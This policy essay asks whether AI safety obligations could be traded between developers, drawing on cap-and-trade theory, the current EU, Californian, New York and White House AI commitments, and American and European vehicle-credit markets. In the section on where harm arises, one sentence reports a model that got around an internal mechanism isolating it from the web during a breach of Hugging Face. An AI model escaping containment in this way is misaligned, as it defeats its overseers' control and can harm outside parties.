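# Tradable safety obligations for frontier AI developers: could they work, and should they be adopted?

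## What it means to trade an obligation, and what AI developers must do now

A tradable obligation is a legal duty that a firm may meet by buying compliance from another firm. The buyer does less than the law requires, the seller does more, and the regulator checks only that together they have done enough. Governments have used tradable obligations mainly to reduce pollution. Power companies trade rights to emit sulphur dioxide, and car makers that sell too few electric cars buy credits from rivals that sell more than required.

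Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, now have safety duties, such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents. None of the main American and European rules lets one developer meet such a duty by paying another. The argument for allowing this is that safety work probably costs some developers a good deal more than others, and where costs differ, trading gets the same amount of work done for less money, or more work for the same money. Whether it would also produce the same amount of safety is much less clear, and depends on exactly what the firms would be trading.

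### Allowances, credits and banking

Trading schemes come in two main designs. Under cap-and-trade, the regulator fixes a total, say a million tonnes of some pollutant a year, and issues that many allowances (or permits), each giving the right to emit or use one unit. Each firm must hand in one allowance for every unit it emits, and a firm that has cut its emissions can sell the allowances it no longer needs. Trading doesn't change the total, which stays at a million tonnes unless somebody cheats.

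Under baseline-and-credit, the regulator sets a required level for each firm, or for each unit of output, instead of a fixed total. A firm that does better than its baseline earns credits, which are certificates it can sell to a firm that falls short. The lack of a fixed total matters most when an industry grows. Suppose a rule allows an average of 2 units of harm per AI model released. Ten releases can then cause 20 units of harm and thirty can cause 60, with every firm obeying the law in both cases. Under a cap of 20, the extra releases would have raised the price of allowances, and total harm would have stayed at 20.

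Either design may permit banking, which means keeping unused credits for later years. A firm that owes 10 units of work, does 18 and sells 5 can bank the other 3 and do 3 fewer next year. Banking moves work earlier, which is usually welcome, but it also lets next year's work fall below the yearly requirement. This hardly matters for a pollutant that builds up over decades, but it might matter for AI because next year's models will probably be more capable than this year's.

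The idea goes back to the Canadian economist John Dales, who proposed a market in pollution rights in *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968). In 1972, David Montgomery proved that a competitive market in licences can meet a pollution target at the lowest total cost.

### Two firms and twenty units

Suppose firms A and B each owe 10 units of safety work. The arithmetic is the same whether a unit is a standard set of tests on a model or a month of a research team's time. The marginal cost, or the cost of one more unit, is *q* for A and 3*q* for B, in millions of dollars, where *q* is the number of units the firm has already done. Each firm's marginal cost rises as it does more work, and B's rises three times as fast as A's. Adding up the marginal costs gives a total of *q*²/2 for A and 3*q*²/2 for B. If each firm does its own 10 units, A spends $50 million and B spends $150 million, for a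 total of $200 million.

Now the firms can trade, one unit at a time. An eleventh unit costs A $10.5 million, and B saves $28.5 million by skipping its tenth, so moving that unit from B to A saves $18 million. The next four moves save $14 million, $10 million, $6 million and $2 million. A sixth would lose money, because A would spend $15.5 million to save B $13.5 million. So trading stops with A doing 15 units and B doing 5. At that point both firms have a marginal cost of $15 million per unit, which is the price of a credit. B buys 5 credits from A for $75 million.

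| $ million, except units of work | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of work, no trade | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Cost, no trade | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Units of work, with trade | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Cost of own work, with trade | 112.5 | 37.5 | 150 |
| Payment for 5 credits | receives 75 | pays 75 | 0 |
| Net cost, with trade | 37.5 | 112.5 | 150 |
| Gain from trade | 12.5 | 37.5 | 50 |

Both firms gain from the trade, and they would also gain at other prices. A's five extra units cost it $62.5 million and B saves $112.5 million by doing five fewer, so any total payment between those amounts leaves both better off. The price of $15 million per unit assumes that each firm takes the price as given, which is unrealistic in a market with two firms.

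A regulator that knew both cost curves could order A to do 15 units and B to do 5. But regulators rarely know firms' costs, and firms have an incentive to exaggerate them when asked. With trading, the regulator needs to know only the total it wants. The starting split affects who pays for the work but not who does it. If the law had demanded 5 units from A and 15 from B, A would still do 15 and B would still do 5, at the same total cost of $150 million, but B would pay for 10 credits instead of 5.

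So far, trading only saves money, since the firms do 20 units of work with or without it. A government could use the saving to get more safety work done by raising the requirement. With trading, the $200 million that the firms would have spent without it pays for about 23 units, some 15% more. This is the best argument for tradable obligations as a safety policy rather than a way to save companies money, but it assumes that the government does raise the requirement.

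### What the gain rests on

The arithmetic works only if someone can measure a unit, harm depends only on the total amount of work, the requirement binds, and the penalty for falling short is higher than the price of a credit. AI safety does not obviously meet any of these conditions.

Even computing power, which is about the easiest thing to count in AI development, is hard to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the computing power used to generate artificial training data counts towards the model that learns from it, whether the repeated part of a failed training run counts twice when the run restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and how to count a model that goes on learning after its release. They were criticising laws that apply only to models above a threshold of training compute, where the answers matter mainly to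 firms near the threshold. In a market the answers would matter to every firm, because every unit would have a price. The same paper cites industry estimates from 2025 that post-training, in which developers refine a model's behaviour after its main training, takes 10 to 20 percent of the training budget. A permit scheme that left out post-training would cut each firm's bill by the same share and give every firm a reason to shift work into that stage.

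Safety is harder to measure than computing power. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law clause by clause and found that its central duties rest on methods that do not exist yet. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or progress towards AI that speeds up its own development. Even for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, there are no agreed evaluation methods. A market needs finer measurement than an ordinary rule does, because a credit would certify how much *more* a firm had done than the law required. Khan also notes that the existing state laws, the European code of practice and the voluntary commitments do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so a credit earned under one of them would mean nothing under another.

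Whether trading works also depends on where the harm arises. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, so it doesn't matter which power station makes the cuts. In the example, trading moves 5 units of safety work from B to A. This is harmless only if a unit at A prevents as much damage as a unit at B, and often it would not. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had got around an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web, as Deutscher reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026). Extra containment work at Google would not have helped contain that model. Research is more promising because B can use a safety method that A discovers, provided A publishes it.

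A requirement binds when it makes at least one firm do more than it would have done anyway. If every firm already exceeds its duty, nobody needs a credit and the price is zero. A worse and perhaps more likely case is a requirement that binds only B. Suppose A would do 15 units with or without the law, to protect its reputation. Without trading, A does 15 and B does 10, for a total of 25. With trading, B can buy A's 5 surplus units and cut its own work to 5, so total safety work drops to 20. Both firms have complied, but A has been paid for work it would have done anyway. Economists would say that A's surplus was not *additional*, meaning that the payment did not cause it.

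The penalty matters because a firm can always choose to pay it. If the fine in the example is $10 million per missing unit, B works only until its marginal cost reaches $10 million, at 3⅓ units, and pays fines for the rest. The firms trade no credits, because nobody would pay more than $10 million for one and A cannot produce an eleventh unit for less. Together they complete about 13 units instead of the required 20.

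Actual penalties vary widely. California's frontier AI law caps fines at $1 million per violation. New York's caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so fines of this size would support a credit market only if credits were very cheap or violations added up quickly. The European Union can fine a model's provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that maximum probably exceeds any plausible credit price.

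### What developers must do in December 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes the most detailed binding duties. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which several American developers have signed.

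In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers three states that have enacted frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois. All three laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 came first and has applied since January 2026. The state is still deciding how to implement it, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects those decisions to have consequences well outside California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

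Congress has passed nothing comparable. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes Congress as at an impasse and the president as opposed to federal legislation. The federal measure that does exist is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general), which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX.

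The accord has four elements. Each company is to set up internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check the models' alignment, and stop them from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team is to run the controls, and an external auditor is to verify that they work. An independent committee of the board is to read the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems the auditor finds. According to Deutscher, the signers had already put several of these practices in place, which leaves open whether the accord would make anyone do more.

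The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form its team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on boards is softer, since the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

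All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found no announced mechanism to enforce it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord may still change what companies do, since six chief executives and presidents publicly signed it. But a firm that can miss a deadline without a fine has little reason to pay a rival for a credit, so the accord in its present form could not support a market.

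| Duty or pledge | Status | Who must act | What counts | Could another firm do it instead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | The provider of each model | Documentation, information for firms that build on the model, copyright policy, training-data summary | No; the documents concern the provider's own model |
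| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | As above | The provider, normally above 10²⁵ training operations | Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Outsiders can run tests; the duty stays with the provider |
| California, SB 53 | Applies since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ training operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | No |
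| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| White House Accord, by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary | The six signers | Team formed, auditor hired, timetable announced | The auditor is an outsider, but each signer needs its own |
| White House Accord, by 31 January 2027 | Voluntary | The six signers | Minimum standards in place; board review (an aim only) | No |

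None of these rules allows trading, and a regulator could not add it with a short amendment. Nearly all of the duties are yes-or-no, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident within 15 days, so a developer that complies has no surplus to sell. The main quantities in these laws, training operations and revenue, work as thresholds. A developer that crosses one takes on a fixed set of duties, which do not increase however far it goes past the threshold.

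Trading an obligation is different from contracting out the work, which the rules do permit. When OpenAI hires an auditor, the outside firm still examines OpenAI. Under a tradable duty, OpenAI could skip its own audit and point to a second audit of Google instead. The EU requires a provider based elsewhere to appoint a representative in the Union to handle its paperwork, but the provider keeps the duty. California will accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, if the state has approved that standard, but this only replaces one rule with another for the same firm. Even SB 813 and AB 1405, the California bills that would organise private oversight of AI, deal with who may certify or audit a developer and would not let one developer's certificate stand in for another's.

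The accord's signers declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to the opposite of a tradable obligation. Some academic advice is similar. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large developers as organisations, and to look at matters such as how a company guards its algorithmic secrets and whether it watches for sabotage by insiders. A company that watches its own staff does very little to prevent sabotage at another company, so duties of this sort would be among the worst to trade.

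A legislature that wanted trading would therefore first have to write a quantity into the law. The obvious candidates are computing power, for which permit proposals already exist, the number of evaluations or audits a developer completes, and the money or computing power it devotes to safety research. For each, someone would have to define one unit and decide how much every developer owes before any firm could have a surplus to sell.

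## How car makers trade compliance credits, and what it has saved

Unlike the AI rules, vehicle rules set a number that a firm can exceed. A car maker can beat a fuel-economy standard by 3 miles per gallon, or sell 5,000 more electric cars than the law requires, and earn credits for the surplus. The car industry also resembles AI in having a limited number of large firms that compete for the same customers, which makes it a closer comparison than power companies trading sulphur dioxide permits. Most of the evidence comes from two American baseline-and-credit schemes, the federal Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards and California's zero-emission vehicle (ZEV) mandate.

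### How a fuel-economy credit arises

CAFE applies to a maker's whole fleet, so a model with poor fuel economy is legal if enough efficient ones offset it. Since model year 2011, every model has had a target in miles per gallon (mpg) based on the area between its wheels, with lower targets for larger vehicles. A maker's standard is the average of those targets, weighted by how many of each model it builds. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) compares this standard with the fleet's average in laboratory tests, separately for domestic cars, imported cars and light trucks.

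Both averages are harmonic means, so that they reflect the fuel burned. If a 30-mpg car and a 50-mpg car each travel 150 miles, they burn 5 gallons and 3 gallons. Together they cover 300 miles on 8 gallons, which is 37.5 mpg rather than the simple average of 40.

One credit stands for a tenth of a mile per gallon above the standard, on one vehicle. A maker can bank its credits for five model years, or carry them back to cover a shortfall from the previous three. Carrying credits back amounts to borrowing, because the firm misses its standard now and promises to make up for it later. A maker can also move credits between its own fleets, within limits, and since model year 2011 it has been able to sell them to other makers. However, makers can't use bought credits to meet a separate minimum for domestic cars.

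A maker that is still short of credits pays a fine for each one it lacks. The fine was $5.50 per credit for about two decades and, after long litigation, rose to $14 from model year 2019. Before trading began, several European luxury car makers paid the fine year after year.

### One shortfall, three fines

Suppose a maker called L builds 200,000 large cars with a target of 36 mpg and 200,000 small cars with a target of 45 mpg, which gives it a standard of 40 mpg. The large cars get 30 mpg and the small ones 50, so the fleet averages 37.5 mpg. L is 25 tenths of an mpg short on each of 400,000 cars, so it owes 10 million credits.

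Its rival H builds 250,000 hybrids that average 50 mpg against a standard of 40. H earns 100 credits per car, or 25 million. But 10 million of these would not cover L's shortfall, because an extra tenth of a mile per gallon saves less fuel in an economical car than in a thirsty one. The law requires trades to preserve the total fuel saving, so NHTSA applies a trading ratio. If all the cars travel the same distance over their lives, the ratio is

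(50 × 40) / (37.5 × 40) = 4/3,

where each bracket multiplies a firm's achieved average by its standard, H's on top and L's below. L therefore needs 13.3 million of H's credits.

Suppose L could meet the standard itself by spending $600 per car, or $240 million in total, and H asks $6 per credit. L's choice then depends on the size of the fine.

| Fine per missing credit | L's total fine | Most that L would pay for one of H's credits | What L does |
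|---|---|---|---|
| $5.50 | $55 million | $4.13 | Pays the fine |
| $14 | $140 million | $10.50 | Buys 13.3 million credits for $80 million |
| $0 | $0 | $0 | Nothing |

With the $14 fine, L pays H $80 million for credits instead of spending $240 million on its own cars, so L saves $160 million. The $80 million only moves from one firm to the other, so the industry as a whole saves $240 million minus whatever H spent to earn the credits, which only H knows.

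### California's changing exchange rate

*Essays in Industrial Organization and Environmental Policy* (Pinter 2022), a Harvard dissertation, describes California's electric-car mandate from 2009 to 2017. California and nine other states required the largest car makers to meet a quota of 0.4–1.5% of their sales in the state. Makers could meet it by selling electric cars there or by buying credits from other makers. A maker that still fell short faced a penalty of up to $5,000 per credit.

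The quota is hard to interpret because one car can earn several credits. In the early years, the number depended on the car's range and how fast it could refuel. Tesla's longest-range Model S qualified for 7 credits after Tesla showed that a machine could swap the car's battery in minutes, although hardly any owners ever had a battery swapped. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which runs the scheme, then tightened the definition of fast refuelling.

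From 2018 CARB gave each battery car 0.5 credits plus 0.01 for each mile of range in a laboratory test, up to a total of 4. A car with 250 miles of range earned 3 credits. The requirement for 2025 was 22%, so a maker selling 100,000 cars in the state owed 22,000 credits, which it could earn with about 7,300 such cars, or about 7% of its sales. For 2026 CARB wrote a simpler rule, under which each electric car would count once and the required share would start at 35%. Makers had large stocks of old credits by then, and CARB planned to divide the number of those from battery cars by four.

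The federal scheme converted an electric car's energy use to mpg with an Energy Department formula that divided by a "fuel content factor" of 0.15, which raised the car's rating almost sevenfold. A car that used 300 watt-hours per mile was rated at roughly 270 mpg. Without the factor, it would have been rated at about 41. That one factor therefore determined whether an electric car earned many credits or almost none. A regulator that issued credits for testing AI models would also have to set numbers like this, and would probably have to revise them more often, because a demanding test may become trivial within a year.

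### What models predict

The best-known estimates of the savings come from simulations that economists ran before trading began. In *The Economic Costs of Fuel Economy Standards Versus a Gasoline Tax*, the Congressional Budget Office (2003) estimated that cutting petrol use by 10% through stricter CAFE standards would cost about $3.6 billion a year without trading between firms and about $3.0 billion with it, a saving of roughly 16%.

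*Tradable Fuel Economy Credits* (Rubin, Leiby and Greene, 2009) looks more closely at where such savings come from. It simulates car makers choosing how much fuel-saving technology to install, given its cost, under increasingly flexible rules. In one version, a maker can average only across its own cars and trucks, and in others it can also trade credits with rivals. The simulations cover both a competitive credit market and one in which large firms can influence the price. The most flexible system saved the most money, as one would expect, and market power reduced the savings only modestly.

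A large part of the possible saving, though, came from letting each maker average its own cars with its own trucks, with no trade between firms at all. This matters for AI. If the same held there, a regulator could get much of the benefit by letting each developer decide how to divide its safety work among its own models, and would not need a market between rivals. (It would still need to stop a developer from neglecting its most dangerous model.)

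In *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, Anderson and Sallee (2011) studied what firms had done under a rule that favoured cars able to run on either petrol or a blend that is mostly ethanol. Regulators rated these cars as if drivers used the blend half the time, and counted each gallon of the blend as only 0.15 gallons of fuel. A car that got 20 mpg on petrol and 15 on the blend was therefore rated at 15/0.15 = 100 mpg on the blend and 33 mpg overall, the harmonic mean of 20 and 100. The equipment needed to use the blend cost only $100 to $200 per car.

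A maker that wants to comply at the lowest cost will use this loophole until using it further would cost as much as a real improvement in fuel economy. Outsiders can't see the cost of real improvements, but they can infer it by estimating the cost of the loophole. Anderson and Sallee concluded that tightening the standard by 1 mpg would have cost the makers $9 to $27 per vehicle. The fine at the time for falling 1 mpg short was $55 per vehicle.

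These figures suggest that trading could not have saved much in those years. The marginal cost of complying with a standard 1 mpg higher was about zero per car for makers that beat the standard without trying, $9 to $27 for those using the loophole, and $55 or more for those that paid fines. Moving 1 mpg of compliance from one maker to another would therefore have saved tens of dollars per car. The standards became much stricter after 2011, so later savings may well have been larger.

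The loophole gave car makers their cheapest way to comply, but it saved almost no fuel because few drivers ever bought the ethanol blend. Trading would have spread such credits to every firm that wanted them. Firms in a credit market look for the cheapest credits, and whether those credits reflect real fuel savings depends on the rule that defines them.

### What the trades themselves show

Nobody has directly measured how much the industry has saved through trading. That would require knowing each firm's costs with and without trading, and firms keep their costs secret. Both sides agreed to the trades, which shows that there were savings, but the size of those savings has to be estimated with models.

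Leard and McConnell (2017), in *New Markets for Credit Trading under US Automobile Greenhouse Gas and Fuel Economy Standards*, examined the first years of trading under CAFE and under a parallel scheme that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started in 2012, which measured credits in tons of greenhouse gas. They found that car makers used the new markets but banked many more credits than they sold to each other.

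Some makers kept paying fines. According to Reuters, Stellantis, the parent of Chrysler, paid $190.7 million for model years 2019 and 2020, and General Motors paid $128.2 million for 2016 and 2017. Even if other makers had spare credits, bought credits can't satisfy the domestic minimum, which partly explains why these two didn't buy them. Sellers may also have asked for nearly as much as the fine. The fines show that trading did not remove every shortfall, but they don't prove that the market failed.

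Prices would help settle the matter, but makers negotiate them privately and regulators have published only quantities, so outsiders have had to estimate prices from partial data. Tesla reports its income from credits to shareholders, and CARB publishes how many ZEV credits each firm sells, so one can estimate a price per credit by dividing Tesla's income by the number it sold. In 2014 Hyundai and Kia gave up 4.75 million greenhouse-gas credits in a settlement over misstated fuel economy. The government valued them at more than $200 million, or about $42 per ton. If the estimates below are right, the actual price three years later was probably well under half of that.

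Secret prices weaken the main argument for trading. Firms A and B could find the cheapest split of the work only because both saw the same credit price. A car maker plans a model several years before selling it, and if it doesn't know what credits cost, it can't tell whether a better engine is cheaper than buying them. Two makers may also pay quite different prices for the same credit.

Pinter found another departure from the simple theory in the ZEV and greenhouse-gas markets. Firms bought credits even when they already held large balances, although in the simple theory they have little reason to. Trading also left balances more evenly spread across firms. Pinter explains this with a model in which car makers trade at a competitive price but keep a reserve, because they might be unable to trade at all when they need to.

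Holding credits in reserve is sensible when a maker may be unable to buy them later. Suppose a maker expects to be one ZEV credit short next year, when a credit should cost $2,000, and there is a 20% chance that nobody will sell, in which case it pays a $5,000 penalty. Its expected cost is 0.8 × $2,000 + 0.2 × $5,000 = $2,600, so it should be willing to pay up to $2,600 for a credit today, ignoring interest. The reserve protects the maker, but credits held in reserve can't replace costly work at other companies. AI developers would have at least as much reason to hoard, because there would be few potential sellers.

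### One car, three kinds of credit

For most of the 2010s, an electric car sold in California earned credits under the ZEV mandate, CAFE and the EPA's greenhouse-gas standards at the same time. Leard and McConnell (2020) show in *Interpreting Tradable Credit Prices in Overlapping Vehicle Regulations* that a maker will sell electric cars until the cost of the last one equals the value of all the credits that car earns, so the price of any single kind of credit understates that cost.

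Selling one more zero-emission vehicle cost a maker an estimated $6,000 to $11,000 in 2017. This was more than the price of the ZEV credit, and federal credits made up the difference. For petrol cars, cutting emissions cost an estimated $8 to $16 per ton of carbon. That was almost exactly the sum of the CAFE and greenhouse-gas credit prices, because the two rules reward nearly the same thing.

Rough arithmetic lets us compare these two results. An electric car that replaces a petrol car emitting 250 grams per mile avoids about 49 tons of exhaust carbon dioxide over 195,000 miles. At $6,000 to $11,000 per car, that is roughly $120 to $230 per ton, at least seven times the cost of avoiding a ton with petrol cars. Counting emissions from power stations would widen the gap.

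So even if each market worked perfectly, the three together did not cut emissions at the lowest possible cost. Trading can equalise costs among firms within one scheme, but it can't remove the extra cost when a second scheme requires a more expensive kind of compliance. California required it because it wanted to get electric cars into mass production, as well as cut emissions in the short term. The price of a credit is therefore a poor guide to whether the policy is worth its cost. AI rules in the EU, California and New York already overlap, and if one evaluation earned credits under several of them, the price in any one market would be just as hard to interpret.

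### How the American credits lost their value

The value of these credits depended on penalties, and in 2025 Congress removed most of those penalties. In June it withdrew the federal approval behind California's requirements for 2026 onwards, using the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel recent federal rules by simple majority. California and ten other states sued the same day. That month the Transportation Department also declared that the Biden administration's fuel-economy rules had exceeded its legal authority. Claims Journal's *US Declares Biden Fuel Economy Rules Exceeded Legal Authority* (2025) reports that the department objected because NHTSA had set the standards on the assumption that carmakers would keep making large numbers of electric cars.

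In July 2025, a budget law cut the fine for breaking CAFE standards to zero, though the standards stayed in force. NHTSA told car makers that they faced no fines going back to model year 2022 (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump Rescinding Rule Incentivizing EV Production So Automakers Meet Fuel Economy Requirements*). The change quickly affected credit sellers. In August, Rivian, an American maker of electric vehicles, lowered its forecast for 2025 credit sales from about $300 million to $160 million.

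In December 2025 NHTSA proposed to end credit trading between manufacturers, partly because it saw the payments to makers of electric cars as a windfall. The ban would start in model year 2028, according to Gibson Dunn's *NHTSA Proposes Overhaul of Fuel Economy Standards* (2025). NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025) also proposes to base the standards on petrol and diesel vehicles alone, leaving out both electric cars and credits. If electric cars still count towards a maker's average, any maker that sells many of them will easily beat such standards. Credits would then be plentiful and cheap even if a fine existed.

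In February 2026 the greenhouse-gas credits also lost their legal basis when EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. The same month, the Energy Department (DOE, 2026) removed the fuel content factor, citing a federal appeals court ruling that it was unlawful. A year earlier, this would have seriously hurt carmakers that counted electric cars toward compliance. The Detroit News (2026) judged that it was unlikely to affect compliance, because the administration had already greatly weakened the rules and the fines were gone.

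NHTSA signed its final CAFE rule on 25 September 2026. The agency expects an average of about 34.9 mpg by model year 2031, compared with 50.4 mpg under the previous standards and about 30.1 mpg in 2024, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026). It is less clear whether the rule also ends trading. The summary of NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) lists amendments to the part of the federal code that governs credit trading and to "other compliance pathways", but does not mention a ban.

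A fuel economy credit is worth no more than the penalty it lets its owner avoid, and that penalty is now zero. Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* refers to "seemingly inconsequential standards with no penalties".

Credits may still have some value because the fines could return. Shepardson reports that car makers worry that a future administration will restore them. If a maker saw a 20% chance that a government would bring back the $14 fine and apply it to this year's cars, a credit covering one unit of shortfall would be worth at most $2.80 to it today. Credits expire after five years, so the fine would have to return fairly soon.

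Removing the fine would have made a fixed rule ineffective too. But under a credit scheme, some firms do more than the law requires and expect to be rewarded later, so a repeal hurts them most. The more an AI developer doubted that the law would last, the less surplus safety work it would do, even while the penalty was still in force.

### Pools in Europe and allowances in Britain

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each maker's new cars, and lets makers form pools that count as a single firm. The industry-wide target for 2025 was 93.6 grams per kilometre, adjusted for the weight of each maker's cars. In 2025 the EU allowed makers to meet their targets on average over the three years to 2027. The penalty is €95 per car for each gram over the target, so a maker that sells 500,000 cars at 10 grams over owes €475 million. It could eliminate that excess by pooling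 with a firm that sold about 53,000 electric cars, since each counts as zero grams against a target of about 94. Each electric car is worth up to about €8,900 to the pool, and the members negotiate privately how to share the savings.

Because of competition law, independent makers in a pool may share only their average emissions, their target and the number of cars they have registered. A pool of AI developers would need similar limits, but they would be harder to set because evidence about a model's safety often reveals what the model can do.

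Britain has had its own scheme since 2024. It gives each maker free allowances for cars that are not fully electric, and the maker can buy more from rivals. The electric target for 2026 is 33%, so a firm that sells 100,000 cars receives 67,000 allowances. If 75,000 of its cars burn petrol, it must obtain another 8,000 allowances or pay £12,000 for each one it lacks, which comes to £96 million if it obtains none. The scheme doesn't cap the total number of non-electric cars, because a maker that sells more cars receives more allowances.

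Makers can also borrow allowances from later years, and can turn lower emissions from their petrol and hybrid cars into allowances. These options make the British target less strict than its headline figure suggests. In 2024 electric cars made up 19.6% of new registrations, against a target of 22%, and the options let makers cover the difference without selling more electric cars that year.

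## Who collects the money when a few rivals trade

When a car maker buys credits, the money usually goes to a company that competes for the same customers. Part of the payment covers the seller's extra cost of earning the credits, and anything above that is *rent*, or windfall.

In the two-firm example, B pays A $75 million for 5 credits that cost A $62.5 million to earn, so A's rent is $12.5 million. A earns this rent because each credit sells for $15 million, although only the last one cost A nearly that much. The rent is also useful, because A would have no reason to take over B's work if it only broke even.

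### Paying for work that would have happened anyway

The rent is much larger if A would have done 15 units anyway, in which case trading cuts total work from 25 units to 20. B saves as much as before by buying credits, so the price is still $15 million per credit and A still collects $75 million, but all of it is now rent because A does no extra work.

A regulator who looked only at the market could not tell these two cases apart, because in both A reports 15 units, B reports 5, and B buys 5 credits for $75 million. The cases differ in what A would have done without the payment. Only A knows that, and A has a strong incentive to say it would have done less.

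The payment might persuade A to do a sixteenth unit, but A would sell that one too, and B would do one fewer. So long as B wants every surplus unit that A can offer, the two firms will deliver exactly the legal minimum of 20 units, whereas without trading they could deliver more.

The leading AI developers probably resemble this second version of A. The companies that signed the White House accord already followed several of its practices, and developers have commercial reasons to test their models, since a dangerous failure would drive customers away. If a legislature set a requirement close to current practice, the leaders would have a stock of credits on the first day. Developers with weaker safety programmes could then buy those credits instead of catching up, and the industry would do less safety work than under the same requirement without trading. The leaders might also add to their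 stock by relabelling ordinary research as safety work.

### Tesla's credit income

Tesla sells only electric cars, so it has a surplus under almost any emissions rule and is now the best-known seller of credits. Tesla (2026) reported selling $1.99 billion of them in 2025, down from a peak of $2.76 billion in 2024. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) shows that this income fell from $380 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $146 million in the second. It fell again to $113 million in the third quarter, 73% less than a year earlier, according to the Tencent News report *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026).

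| Period | Credit revenue, $ million | Operating income, $ million | Credits as a share of operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,790 | 8,891 | 20% |
| 2024 | 2,763 | 7,076 | 39% |
| 2025 | 1,993 | 4,355 | 46% |
| January–September 2026 | 639 | 2,057 | 31% |

The share rose in 2025 even though credit revenue fell, because the rest of Tesla's profit fell faster. Net profit that year was $3.79 billion, about half the 2024 figure, according to electrive's *Double-digit revenue decline* (2026). Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026) lists lower credit revenue among Tesla's reasons for weaker operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. Credit revenue fell by $304 million from a year earlier and operating income fell by $906 million, so lower credit revenue accounts for about a third of the drop in operating income.

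Tesla's expected income from long-term contracts to sell credits has also fallen, from $4.68 billion at the end of 2024 to $841 million a year later and $303 million in March 2026, according to opencapital.sh's *unbilled transaction price allocated to performance obligations*, a table of figures from company accounts.

Tesla's annual report describes standing arrangements at negotiated prices with buyers it doesn't name, but other disclosures have identified several. Fiat Chrysler, now part of Stellantis, and General Motors both bought American credits from Tesla. Fiat Chrysler also joined Tesla's European pool in 2019, and Honda followed in 2020. Stellantis, Toyota, Ford, Mazda and Subaru declared that they would pool with Tesla for 2025.

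### Windfall or reward

NHTSA's complaint about a windfall concerned companies that make only electric cars, which cannot miss a fuel-economy standard. They earn credits on every car they sell, whether or not they have improved anything since the year before, and makers of petrol cars have to pay for those credits. (NHTSA also argued that the payments drained money from the buyers' own investment.)

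Tesla's accounts give this argument some support. A note to the accounts, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Revenue Recognition*, describes the credits as having "negligible incremental costs". Once Tesla has built a car, the credit costs it almost nothing. But the whole payment isn't necessarily economic rent, because the prospect of selling credits may be part of why Tesla built the car, or the factory.

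The main reply to NHTSA is that California's credits rewarded Tesla for putting electric cars into mass production, as the state intended, and helped pay for the work. Tesla made its first quarterly profit, $11 million, in early 2013, when $68 million of its revenue came from California's credits. It then lost money every year until 2020, when it made a net profit of $721 million and sold $1.58 billion of credits. Without the credits, it would have lost money that year too.

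Both sides are probably right about different years. In 2013, Tesla might not have been able to keep building cars without credits. By 2025, its factories could produce well over a million cars a year, and it had good reason to keep them busy with or without credits. Credits brought in about $1,140 per car delivered in the second quarter of 2025 and about $300 a year later, but deliveries rose by 25%. Between the third quarters of the same two years, credit revenue per car fell from about $840 to $230, and deliveries fell by 2%. New models and changes in tax credits also affected these sales, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Tesla earned most of its recent credits on cars it would have sold anyway.

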